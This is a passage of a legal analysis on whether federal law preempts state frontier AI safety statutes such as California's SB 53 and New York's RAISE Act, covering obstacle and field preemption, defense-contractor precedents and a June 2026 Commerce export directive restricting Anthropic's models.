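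The best reply to Thomas is that Congress writes statutes expecting courts to apply the doctrine. It cannot list every state law that might undermine a sanctions program, and it has relied on courts to displace the ones it missed. Souter made this point in *Crosby*, citing "the settled character of implied preemption doctrine". If the Court dropped the doctrine now, older statutes would displace less state law than Congress had reason to expect when it passed them.

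Defenders can also argue that judges often find a statute's purpose in its text. Thomas himself joined Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Crosby*, in which Scalia agreed that Massachusetts had to lose and objected only that Souter had cited unnecessary legislative history. Scalia thought the president's flexibility was "perfectly obvious on the face of this statute". It is unclear whether Thomas would vote the same way today, since the federal act never gave companies a right to sell to Massachusetts.

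Trial judges must still apply obstacle preemption, but the dispute over it matters for AI because it affects how much proof a court will want. The reply to Thomas works well for a statute like the Burma act, whose text gives the president specific powers over a specific country, but badly for a general federal interest in AI leadership, because a judge would have to supply both the purpose and its limits.

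### The June 2026 order on early access

A challenger to SB 53 or the RAISE Act has to name the federal measure that the state law obstructs. The measure must have the force of law and set a limit that states may not exceed. The most obvious candidate is the order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, because it deals directly with the safety of frontier models.

The order responded to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. An analysis published by Mondaq (2026) called the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted rules it saw as a brake on AI. It directed officials to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

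Officials had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company may ask whether a model in development is covered, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause under which the section does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing".

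An executive order can preempt state law when the president uses power that Congress gave him, as Clinton did when he banned new investment in Burma. The voluntary framework imposes no duty on developers, so it contains no federal command that a state law could contradict or punish a company for obeying.

The challenger's best argument is that the federal government deliberately chose a voluntary system, much as regulators left carmakers a choice in *Geier*, the airbag case. But the regulators in *Geier* had written a binding rule under a statute and explained why they wanted a mix of safety devices.

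*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) is closer to the AI order. After a woman fell from a motorboat and was killed by its propeller, her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied these guards and decided not to require them. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suit, because a decision not to regulate does not by itself bar states from acting. Declining to require federal licenses is a similar decision, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a license to release a model.

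The state laws also interfere very little with the program in practice. A developer's transparency report is not due until the model's release, which comes after the government's early look. California does not count giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation as a release. Neither law penalizes a company for cooperating with federal testers.

Classified test results are the one likely source of conflict. The government may share its assessments with developers, so a company could hold classified findings about its own model. Those findings could be relevant to the confidential internal-use summaries that large developers must give both states, and the redaction clauses do not cover those summaries. If a state demanded the classified findings, federal secrecy law would prevail because the company could not lawfully disclose them. The rest of its reporting duty would still apply.

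Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) advised developers that the framework would shape expectations about access before release. A challenger could go further and argue that the program is not voluntary in practice, especially after the June export action against Anthropic. According to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, a nonprofit watchdog has made a version of that claim in a lawsuit seeking federal records, accusing the administration of running a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

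The accusation would not help a preemption claim much, even if it were true. Informal pressure is not supreme federal law, even when companies are afraid to resist it. A court would also struggle to decide whether California had obstructed standards that nobody outside the program could read.

### Testing agreements and the Defense Production Act

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that does not regulate companies. The Washington Examiner reported that Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the government access to their models for national security purposes.

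Agreements like these can bind the company and the government, but no one else. The agreements in *Belmont* and *Garamendi* preempted state law because the president had made them with foreign governments. A company cannot exempt itself from a state's safety law by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency.

The terms could still matter in California because SB 53 has an exception for conflicting federal contracts. If a testing agreement counts as a contract and forbids a company from disclosing certain results, the company could leave them out of its California filings. In New York, a developer could omit them only if a federal statute or regulation supported the secrecy term.

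The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a stronger candidate because it is a statute that lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before other orders and demand information about the industries that national defense relies on. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

President Biden used the information power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report safety-test results to the Commerce Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that the states later adopted. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Even if it were still in force, it would work more as a floor than a ceiling, since it required reports to the federal government without forbidding companies to report to anyone else.

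A priority order would raise a harder question. Suppose the president ordered a developer to supply a model to the Defense Department immediately, and the developer had not filed the disclosure statement that the RAISE Act requires. New York could not hold up the delivery because of the missing statement. The Defense Production Act also protects companies from damages and penalties for acts that result from obeying an order under it.

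This protection depends on an actual order. During the pandemic, President Trump invoked the act to keep meat plants running, and Tyson Foods relied on federal involvement when the families of workers who had died sued it. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), the Fifth Circuit refused to let the company move the suits to federal court, finding that the government had at most strongly encouraged it to stay open. The case was about which court should hear the claims, not preemption, but a developer that voluntarily shared a model would have the same difficulty showing that the government had compelled it to do so.

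Under current law, a general obstacle challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act should fail because the federal measures closest to their subject are voluntary, and the mandatory ones either regulate something else or are unused.

### What Congress could enact

Congress could change this quickly. Deeks and Eichensehr recommend that Congress specify in each security statute whether it displaces or permits state laws. They think state measures can fill gaps in federal protection and force federal officials to explain their choices, so they do not want Congress to displace those measures by accident.

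The most developed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far. Section 111 would require published safety frameworks, documents about each model and incident reports, with some wording taken almost verbatim from California's SB 53. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for these documents, which California cannot do under SB 53.

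Section 112 would create a system of outside audits by federally licensed auditors. CAISI would run it as a regulator separate from the standards institute, with $100 million a year.

In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release, which would cover most of what the state safety frameworks deal with. The draft exempts "post-deployment activities", so a state might be able to keep requiring reports of incidents after release.

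No earlier federal preemption statute had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have little to guide them. Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does instead of how the state labels it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a case about California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court treated the ban as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state impose.

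On that reading, the draft would reach well beyond the frontier laws. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly preempt California's training-data law, Colorado's replacement AI law and a Texas ban on developing systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also preempt state child-safety rules for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

He considers the current draft worse than no law, mainly because it would also block laws that states have not yet written. He would accept a narrower trade in which new federal duties replaced only the matching state ones. That design seems better because it would remove the duplication that companies complain about while letting states respond to harms the federal law does not address.

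In July 2026 the proposal was still a discussion draft that its sponsors had not formally introduced. Even under a final text, courts could apply obstacle preemption. The Court did so in *Geier*, although the statute there had both an express preemption clause and a clause preserving state lawsuits. A state law that fell outside the ban on regulating development could therefore still be challenged for obstructing detailed federal safety rules.

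## Whether national defense is closed to state regulation

Field preemption can invalidate a state law that obstructs no federal program if the law regulates a subject that belongs entirely to the federal government. A challenger to SB 53 or the RAISE Act would therefore want to argue that the field is national defense and that it includes frontier AI. If a court agreed, the challenger would not need to prove a conflict with federal law.

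The Supreme Court has never held that everything touching national defense is closed to state regulation. It has closed narrower subjects, including the registration of foreign nationals and sedition against the United States, and in those cases Congress had already legislated in detail.

### How courts find a closed field

Courts infer that a field is closed to state regulation either from federal rules so pervasive that Congress "left no room for the States to supplement" them, or from a dominant federal interest in the subject. Both tests come from *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator*, and lawyers usually argue them together.

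In 1939, Pennsylvania ordered most foreign nationals aged 18 or over to register every year, pay a dollar, and carry an identity card that any police officer could demand to see. Congress passed its own registration act in 1940, while a challenge to the state law was on appeal. The federal act required fingerprints but only one registration, kept the records secret, and did not make anyone carry a card. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled that Pennsylvania could not enforce its law. Justice Hugo Black wrote that once Congress had enacted "a complete scheme of regulation", states could not add to it.

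Black relied both on the completeness of the federal scheme and on its subject, since mistreating foreigners could provoke their governments. He expressly left open whether federal power over the subject was exclusive even if Congress never used it. A challenger who argues that defense is closed to the states even without a federal statute would need a court to accept the argument Black set aside.

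Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, dissenting with two colleagues, called the idea of an occupied field "vague and illusory". "Every Act of Congress occupies some field," he wrote, so a court must know where the field ends before deciding whether a state has entered it. He thought foreigners could comply with two registration laws as easily as Americans file two income tax returns.

The Supreme Court came closest to recognizing a national defense field in *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956). A Pennsylvania court had sentenced Steve Nelson, an acknowledged Communist Party member, to 20 years in prison for sedition against the United States. The state's highest court threw out the conviction because the federal Smith Act punished the same conduct, and the Supreme Court affirmed, 6–3.

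Chief Justice Earl Warren gave three reasons. Congress had passed several statutes against subversion that, taken together, left no room for state sedition laws. Sedition against the nation was a matter of "vital national concern" and not a local enforcement problem. State prosecutions could disrupt the federal program, because the president had asked local police to send what they learned to the FBI, and Pennsylvania let private citizens start a prosecution.

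Warren also wrote that, under the ruling, a state could still protect itself "against sabotage or attempted violence of all kinds". It could also punish an act that was a federal crime if the state offense protected a local interest. For example, passing counterfeit money is a federal crime, but a state may prosecute the fraud on the person who accepted it.

These limits help defend the frontier AI statutes, which concern mass deaths, cyberattacks and property damage. Those harms are much closer to sabotage and violence than to advocating revolution.

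The Justice Department had sided with Pennsylvania. It wrote in its brief, which Justice Stanley Reed quoted in dissent, that state sedition laws had not impeded enforcement of the Smith Act in 15 years. The majority was interpreting what Congress had done, so it ruled against the state anyway. That reasoning should also apply now that the department opposes state AI laws. Its officials can offer evidence that a state law interferes with their work, but they cannot bar states from a field that Congress left open.

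The modern statement of the doctrine comes from *Arizona v. United States* (2012), a Supreme Court case about a state law that made it a crime not to carry federal registration papers. Arizona argued that it had only adopted the federal rule. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered that in an occupied field "even complementary state regulation is impermissible". The law would also have let Arizona prosecute people whom federal officials had decided not to prosecute.

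Kennedy analyzed another provision, which made it a crime for unauthorized immigrants to seek work, under obstacle preemption. He explained that in *De Canas v. Bica* (1976) the Court had upheld a California law against hiring such immigrants because Congress then had only "a peripheral concern" with their employment. Ten years later Congress built a comprehensive system, and the states lost much of their freedom to regulate that employment. States could lose their freedom to regulate AI in the same way, but only after Congress acts.

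### State laws that touch on war

The main precedent for state involvement in war arose from a speech that Joseph Gilbert, an organizer for the Nonpartisan League, gave at a public meeting in Minnesota in August 1917. He said that newspapers had stampeded the country into war and that the people should have voted on conscription. Minnesota had made it a crime to teach that its citizens should not help the United States fight a war, and a court fined Gilbert $500 and sent him to jail for a year.

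In *Gilbert v. Minnesota* (1920), the Supreme Court rejected Gilbert's argument that only Congress could legislate on the subject because the Constitution gives it the powers to declare war and raise armies. Justice Joseph McKenna agreed that a state cannot raise or direct the national army, but thought it could use its police powers to stop its citizens from undermining the war effort. He added that Minnesota could have passed the law simply to keep the peace, since Gilbert's audience had interrupted and threatened him.

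Chief Justice Edward White dissented because he thought Congress had occupied the whole field. Justice Louis Brandeis also dissented, arguing that the law infringed both free speech and Congress's exclusive power over the armed forces.

*Gilbert* is weak support for a broad state role in defense. Its free-speech ruling would fail under modern First Amendment law, and Warren distinguished the case in *Nelson* by treating Minnesota's law as "a local police measure". A state defending an AI law can still use *Gilbert* for the narrower point that a public safety rule is not invalid merely because it also affects a military matter.

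The Supreme Court case *Uphaus v. Wyman* (1959) arose from the New Hampshire attorney general's investigation into whether "subversive persons" were in the state. Willard Uphaus, who ran a summer camp with political speakers, refused to hand over its guest lists, and a state court ordered him jailed until he did. He argued that, under *Nelson*, the Smith Act had displaced the state's investigation.

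Justice Tom Clark wrote that this argument "sweeps too broad". *Nelson* had stopped states from punishing the conduct that the Smith Act punished, but not from investigating threats to themselves or demanding the records of a corporation they had chartered. The four dissenters objected on free-speech grounds, and later decisions have given associations much more protection from such demands. But on preemption, the case supports a distinction between gathering information and punishing the federal offense. SB 53's incident reports are mostly a way to gather information.

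A challenger could also cite *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022), in which an Army reservist sued Texas for refusing to accommodate his war injuries in his state job. The Court allowed the suit because the states, when they joined the Union, had agreed to give way to national policy on raising and maintaining the military. That policy was a statute, so the decision shows how much Congress can do with its war powers, but does not establish that those powers exclude the states when Congress has not acted.

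### Nuclear power, a field Congress filled

Nuclear power is an example of a closed field in a technology with both civilian and military uses. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors under federal licenses, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now issues. A 1959 amendment let federal regulators hand some of their powers to states by agreement. It also preserved the states' authority to regulate nuclear activities for purposes other than protection from radiation.

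In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's freeze on new nuclear plants. Justice Byron White wrote that the federal government had "occupied the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", so a freeze based on radiation safety would have been invalid. But the Court accepted California's explanation that it was worried about cost, and declined to search for a hidden motive.

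Even on nuclear safety, federal law does not displace all state law. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at an Oklahoma plant that made plutonium fuel, discovered in 1974 that plutonium had contaminated her body and apartment. She died in a car crash days later, and her father sued the plant's owner. A jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a company much as a fine does. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that federal law did not bar punitive damages, because Congress had assumed that injured people could still sue under state law.

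In *English v. General Electric* (1990), a laboratory technician said her employer had punished her for reporting nuclear safety violations. The Supreme Court unanimously let her sue under state law for emotional distress. It said a state law falls within the field closed to states only if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiation safety by those who build or run nuclear facilities.

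In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court justices disagreed about the role of a state's motives in preemption. Virginia bans uranium mining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not regulate uranium mining on private land, but it does regulate milling, which separates uranium from the ore, and the radioactive waste that milling leaves behind. A company that wanted to mine a deposit at Coles Hill argued that the state had banned mining because it feared radiation from milling and its waste.

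Six justices upheld the ban but split evenly on the reasoning:

- Justice Neil Gorsuch, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that field preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". He warned that legislators vote for many reasons and that hunting for hidden ones threatens both federalism and individual liberty.
- Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought the case did not require such a broad attack on inquiries into motive. The federal act left mining unregulated, so Virginia's reasons did not matter.

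Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, joined by Justices Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito. He agreed that mining safety was outside the federal field but thought a state could not use a mining ban to regulate milling and waste indirectly. SCOTUSblog's *Virginia’s moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* observed that the decision left unclear what role a state's purpose should play.

If judges may examine motives, either side could use them in a dispute over a state AI law. A challenger could search legislators' speeches for signs that a safety law was really about military rivalry with China. The state could use its motive as a defense, as California did in 1983, by showing that it wanted to protect consumers. Gorsuch's approach seems better suited to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because their text states the duties plainly and the lawmakers who voted for them surely had mixed reasons.

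### How AI regulation compares

| Feature | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main federal statute | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | No statute governing the safety of frontier models |
| Licensing agency | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None |
| Federal safety rules | Detailed and binding | Voluntary testing and early access |
| Division of roles | Federal control of radiation safety; states keep economic and other non-radiation matters | None enacted |
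| Control of information | Nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment someone creates it | Ordinary classification rules and export controls |
| Compensation for accidents | A federal scheme under the Price-Anderson Act | None specific to AI |

The greatest weakness of a field claim is that no federal statute divides responsibility for AI between the federal government and the states. In the nuclear cases, the justices could read the statute to find the field's limits. A judge asked to find an AI field would have to invent its limits, and could draw them around model training, catastrophic risk, military use or the whole industry. Stone's complaint in *Hines* applies fully here, since that case at least involved a federal act.

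Some advocates of stricter regulation want Congress to borrow from the nuclear model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a federal approval system for releasing models and a secrecy system, based on the Atomic Energy Act, for dangerous AI research. They conclude that federal agencies would need new legislation to run an approval system. Their analysis concerns limits on federal power, but it also undercuts the claim that federal law already occupies the field of AI, because if agencies still need Congress to grant them licensing power, Congress has not yet built the kind of system that would exclude the states.

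Even a nuclear-style statute might not displace everything in the frontier laws. Under *English*, a court would ask whether a state duty directly and substantially affects the developer's safety decisions. A state minimum standard for safeguards would probably fail. California's whistleblower protections would have a good chance of surviving, since they resemble the claim in *English*. A duty to publish a safety framework is harder to classify, because the company chooses its own safeguards but faces penalties if it departs from them.

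### Models built for the military

The challenger has a much stronger case when a state applies its law to a model that a company supplies to the armed forces. Even without an act of Congress, intergovernmental immunity prevents states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors.

*United States v. Washington* (2022) concerned Hanford, a federal site in Washington State that produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. Cleaning it up exposes workers to radiation and toxic chemicals. Washington made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford to get workers' compensation by presuming that their jobs caused certain illnesses. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because it raised costs only for federal contractors. Congress had let states apply their general workers' compensation laws on federal land but had not clearly permitted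 a special rule for the government's own projects.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not discriminate in this way. They cover developers based on computing power and revenue, so a company has the same duties whether its customers are hospitals or the Air Force. A state that required extra audits of models sold to the Pentagon would have the same problem as Washington State.

The Supreme Court has upheld neutral state reporting rules even for military suppliers. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), it ruled 5–4 that the state could require distillers to report their liquor shipments to military bases and label the bottles. The federal government objected that the rules would raise its costs. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, concluded that higher costs did not invalidate the rules, because the state was regulating the suppliers and not the military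 itself.

A neutral law can still be unconstitutional if it gives a state control over a federal operation. California banned private detention centers in 2019, although federal immigration officials in the state relied on them almost entirely. An eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) that the ban was probably unconstitutional. Although the ban regulated private companies, it in effect overrode a federal decision about how to hold detainees.

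The disclosure statement requirements in New York and Illinois are the provisions most vulnerable to this argument. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court held that Arkansas could not punish a contractor for building at an Air Force base without a state license, because federal officials had already judged the company fit for the job. New York's requirement is much weaker than a licensing requirement, because the state cannot refuse a filing over a model's risks. Still, if New York tried to stop a military supplier's work over a missing statement, *Leslie Miller* would be a strong defense. A fine for filing late would be easier to uphold.

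In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a 5–4 majority that state law cannot hold a military contractor liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. The case arose after a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia and its copilot drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, since water pressure held it shut.

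In *Boyle*, Scalia wrote that if an official orders stock helicopters by model number and they happen to have hatches that open outward, the government has no particular interest in that feature. The Defense Department may likewise buy access to a general model without specifying how the developer should have trained it. *Boyle* would then give the developer little protection, even from a lawsuit over the model's design.

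The result could differ if the Pentagon ordered a version with a particular safeguard removed. If the developer's published framework promised that safeguard on every model and New York sought a penalty for breaking the promise, the state would be punishing the company for building what the military specified. *Boyle* concerned injury lawsuits, not regulatory penalties, but its reasoning should cover this case. The company could also avoid the problem by rewriting its framework in advance.

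The Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for acts that result "directly or indirectly" from obeying a federal order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under such orders asked the government to reimburse what they had paid to settle veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court refused because the act gives companies a defense, not a right to repayment. An AI developer would also have to show that its violation of state law resulted directly or indirectly from the order. An order to prioritize delivery of a model, for example, would not be the reason the company failed to publish a framework for its commercial products.

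California's exception for conflicting federal contracts would settle many of these cases without a constitutional ruling, for example when a contract requires secrecy or a design that SB 53 would penalize. New York and Illinois have no such exception, so developers there would have to rely on federal secrecy law, *Boyle* or intergovernmental immunity.

These protections make it difficult to strike down a whole statute because of its effect on military work. Most of what the laws regulate is commercial, and a court can bar a particular penalty when a state applies its law to a federal project.

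### Whether frontier AI is inherently a defense technology

An advocate of federal control could reply that separating commercial from military models is artificial, because the same system can write a company's software and find weaknesses in an adversary's software. The director of the National Security Agency already decides which models the June 2026 early-access program covers. The states themselves list biological weapons and cyberattacks among the dangers they want to prevent. On this view, any state rule for frontier developers affects national defense, whoever the customer is.

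Military usefulness has never been enough to exempt a company from state law. States tax weapons manufacturers, regulate their workplaces and hear lawsuits over their products. The defense Scalia created in *Boyle* for particular design choices would have been unnecessary if state law did not otherwise apply to defense contractors.

States have also acted against the weapons that their AI laws mention. California and New York both make possessing biological weapons a state crime, although federal law does too. A state that may prosecute a person for possessing a biological weapon has a sound claim to ask a company how it prevents its product from helping to make one. Defense includes protecting residents from attack, which overlaps with the oldest part of the states' police powers.

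History does not support a complete separation of federal and state roles either. Deeks and Eichensehr write that the view of foreign relations as purely federal "has never been totally accurate". They call the recent wave of state security laws "entrepreneurial federalism", meaning that states are creating a role for themselves outside any federal program. A challenger could use that description against California, since the federal government did not ask it to regulate frontier models. But Deeks and Eichensehr think state action can be useful because it challenges groupthink among federal officials.

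The defense argument is more persuasive for espionage. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and someone died as a result, the developer would have to report the theft to a state office while the FBI was investigating. *Nelson* treated uncoordinated state action on subversion as a danger to federal investigations. A state would have a weak case for demanding evidence that federal agents had asked the company to keep secret, or for starting its own search for the spies. A court could forbid those steps and still require the developer to report that the incident had happened.

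## Whether export controls leave room for state AI rules

Export controls are federal rules on sending goods, software or technical information abroad or to foreign nationals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks, the furthest the federal government has gone in controlling the release of a frontier model. A challenger to SB 53 or the RAISE Act could argue that states must stay out of a subject when federal officials have that much power over it. No provision of the export statute expressly bars state regulation, so the challenger would have to infer a bar from the statute as a whole or from the Constitution's clauses on foreign trade.

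### Licenses, deemed exports and published information

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate exports of items under U.S. jurisdiction. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover civilian items with military uses. Weapons fall under separate State Department rules. The act also lets Commerce change its export rules without first asking for public comment, as BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) explains.

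BIS keeps a list of controlled items. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, and most consumer products can go to most countries without one. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

The regulations also cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An engineer can export technology by emailing a controlled design to Berlin, or by showing it to a German colleague in Boston. Showing it to the colleague is a "deemed export", which the regulations treat as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. U.S. permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign for this purpose.

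A deemed export requires a "release" that reveals the technology. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 action, BIS took the position in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough. For example, a foreign janitor with a key to the laboratory has not received an export until he reads the design or someone shows it to him.

The regulations exclude information that is already public or that someone makes public without restricting who can pass it on, for example by posting it on an open website. This exclusion removes most of the possible conflict with the state publication duties, because the text of a safety framework stops being subject to the regulations once the developer posts it. If federal law separately forbids publishing some detail, such as classified information, the state laws let the developer redact it.

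### Controls on model weights

BIS first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and approved companies. BIS reasoned that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. It exempted models whose developers had published the weights, and it put no new limits on using a model from abroad through an app or programming interface.

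According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the new control applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 uses the same figure, which a challenger could present as proof that California is regulating the same strategic technology as Commerce. But SB 53 also covers models with public weights, which BIS did not control. BIS was concerned with where the weights were stored and who could obtain them, while California asks how the developer manages catastrophic risk. A company could have obtained a federal license to keep its weights in Brazil and still published its framework in California.

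The weights control never took practical effect. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine (2025). The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026. The removal included the list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

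The rule that replaced it, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires an exporter to get a license to ship advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data center that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The aim is to stop those companies from training advanced models on rented American chips. The rule places no duty on a developer that trains a model in the United States and sells access to it.

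As of December 2026, no listed federal control on frontier model weights exists for a state law to conflict with. BIS can still restrict weights going to particular recipients or uses, and it can add a new entry quickly. The policy has reversed twice in two years. If a state law's validity depended on whether BIS currently listed model weights, SB 53 could become invalid and then valid again without California amending it.

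### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before the company could export its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models or give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, as Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

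The two sides disagree about why this was necessary. Rozenshtein reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the administration had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that it believed could produce a working cyber weapon. According to the administration, Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had exposed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

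Commerce eased the restrictions in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. On June 30, the department dropped the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

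The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a license. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. For this one, Commerce cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

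Both are an awkward fit. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military intelligence regulation to require a license for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the act's interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

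The larger difficulty is whether using a model counts as an export at all. There are three ways to describe what Anthropic would have been exporting, and they lead to different results:

- **The weights.** This is the easiest theory to defend, because weights are information that someone could copy and run. But customers never receive them. A control on weights would have applied to foreign employees who work with them directly, and to nobody who only typed questions into Claude.
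- **The outputs.** If a model tells a user how to build a controlled item, the answer itself may be technology. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably support this. The letter, however, restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the letter actually restricted, and it is the weakest theory. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software on an American server as outside the regulations. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the act to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if the act already applied.

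Commerce could reply that access to a powerful model gives away more than access to ordinary software, since a rival can train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. That comparison seems right, but copying a model through its answers has become easy enough that BIS could reasonably write a new rule about it.

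A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. The government withdrew the letter a week later, which gave it an argument that the case was moot. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute that usually governs judicial review of agencies, which leaves challengers with narrower grounds for suing.

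### What the directive implies for control over release

The Commerce Department showed that it can take a model off the market in one evening, so other developers have good reason to consult it before their next release.

The directive's legal reach was much narrower. It required a license for foreign persons but did not prohibit Americans from using either model. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have kept serving Americans without permission. Commerce also did not set a safety standard for the models or approve them as safe when it lifted the restrictions.

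The directive did not conflict with SB 53, which was already in force. SB 53 never requires a company to offer a model to anyone, so a developer that withdraws one on federal orders does not violate it. The developer can still carry out its other duties under the law, such as following its published framework and reporting incidents, while the model is offline. The worst inconvenience might be that the company would have to reassign its risk summaries if the foreign employee who normally writes them could not use the model.

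A future letter could conflict with a state law more directly. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), a case about drug warnings, the Supreme Court said that an agency's action can preempt state law only if it has the force of law and falls within the authority Congress gave the agency. A valid license requirement addressed to one company should pass that test. If Commerce ordered a developer not to release certain technical data to foreign persons, and a state ordered it to give those data to a foreign auditor, the federal order would preempt the state's. But a court would first have to find that Commerce had the authority it claimed, and the June letter would have been a poor test case for the government.

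### Whether the act excludes state law

The 2018 act has only one express preemption clause, in its part on foreign boycotts. The clause, at 50 U.S.C. 4842(c), displaces state laws about "restrictive trade practices or boycotts fostered or imposed by foreign countries".

The clause is so narrow because of its history. In the 1970s the Arab League pressed American companies to stop doing business with Israel, and New York and several other states passed laws against cooperating. Companies complained that trade was moving to ports in states without such laws. In 1977 Congress replaced the state laws with a single federal rule, and it carried the clause forward into the 2018 act.

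A state defending its AI law would argue that Congress could have displaced other state laws in this statute but did so only for boycotts. The clause covers state rules on "the furnishing of information" about boycotts, so Congress had considered that a state reporting duty might interfere. Yet it included no similar provision for safety information. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of inference in *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), a case about truck brakes, but it added that an express clause does not rule out implied preemption of matters the clause does not cover.

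The inference has some weight, but Congress may have left a preemption clause out of the licensing part because no state was licensing exports and no one expected one to. The clause Congress did include defeats any claim that the act expressly preempts SB 53, which leaves a challenger with field and obstacle preemption.

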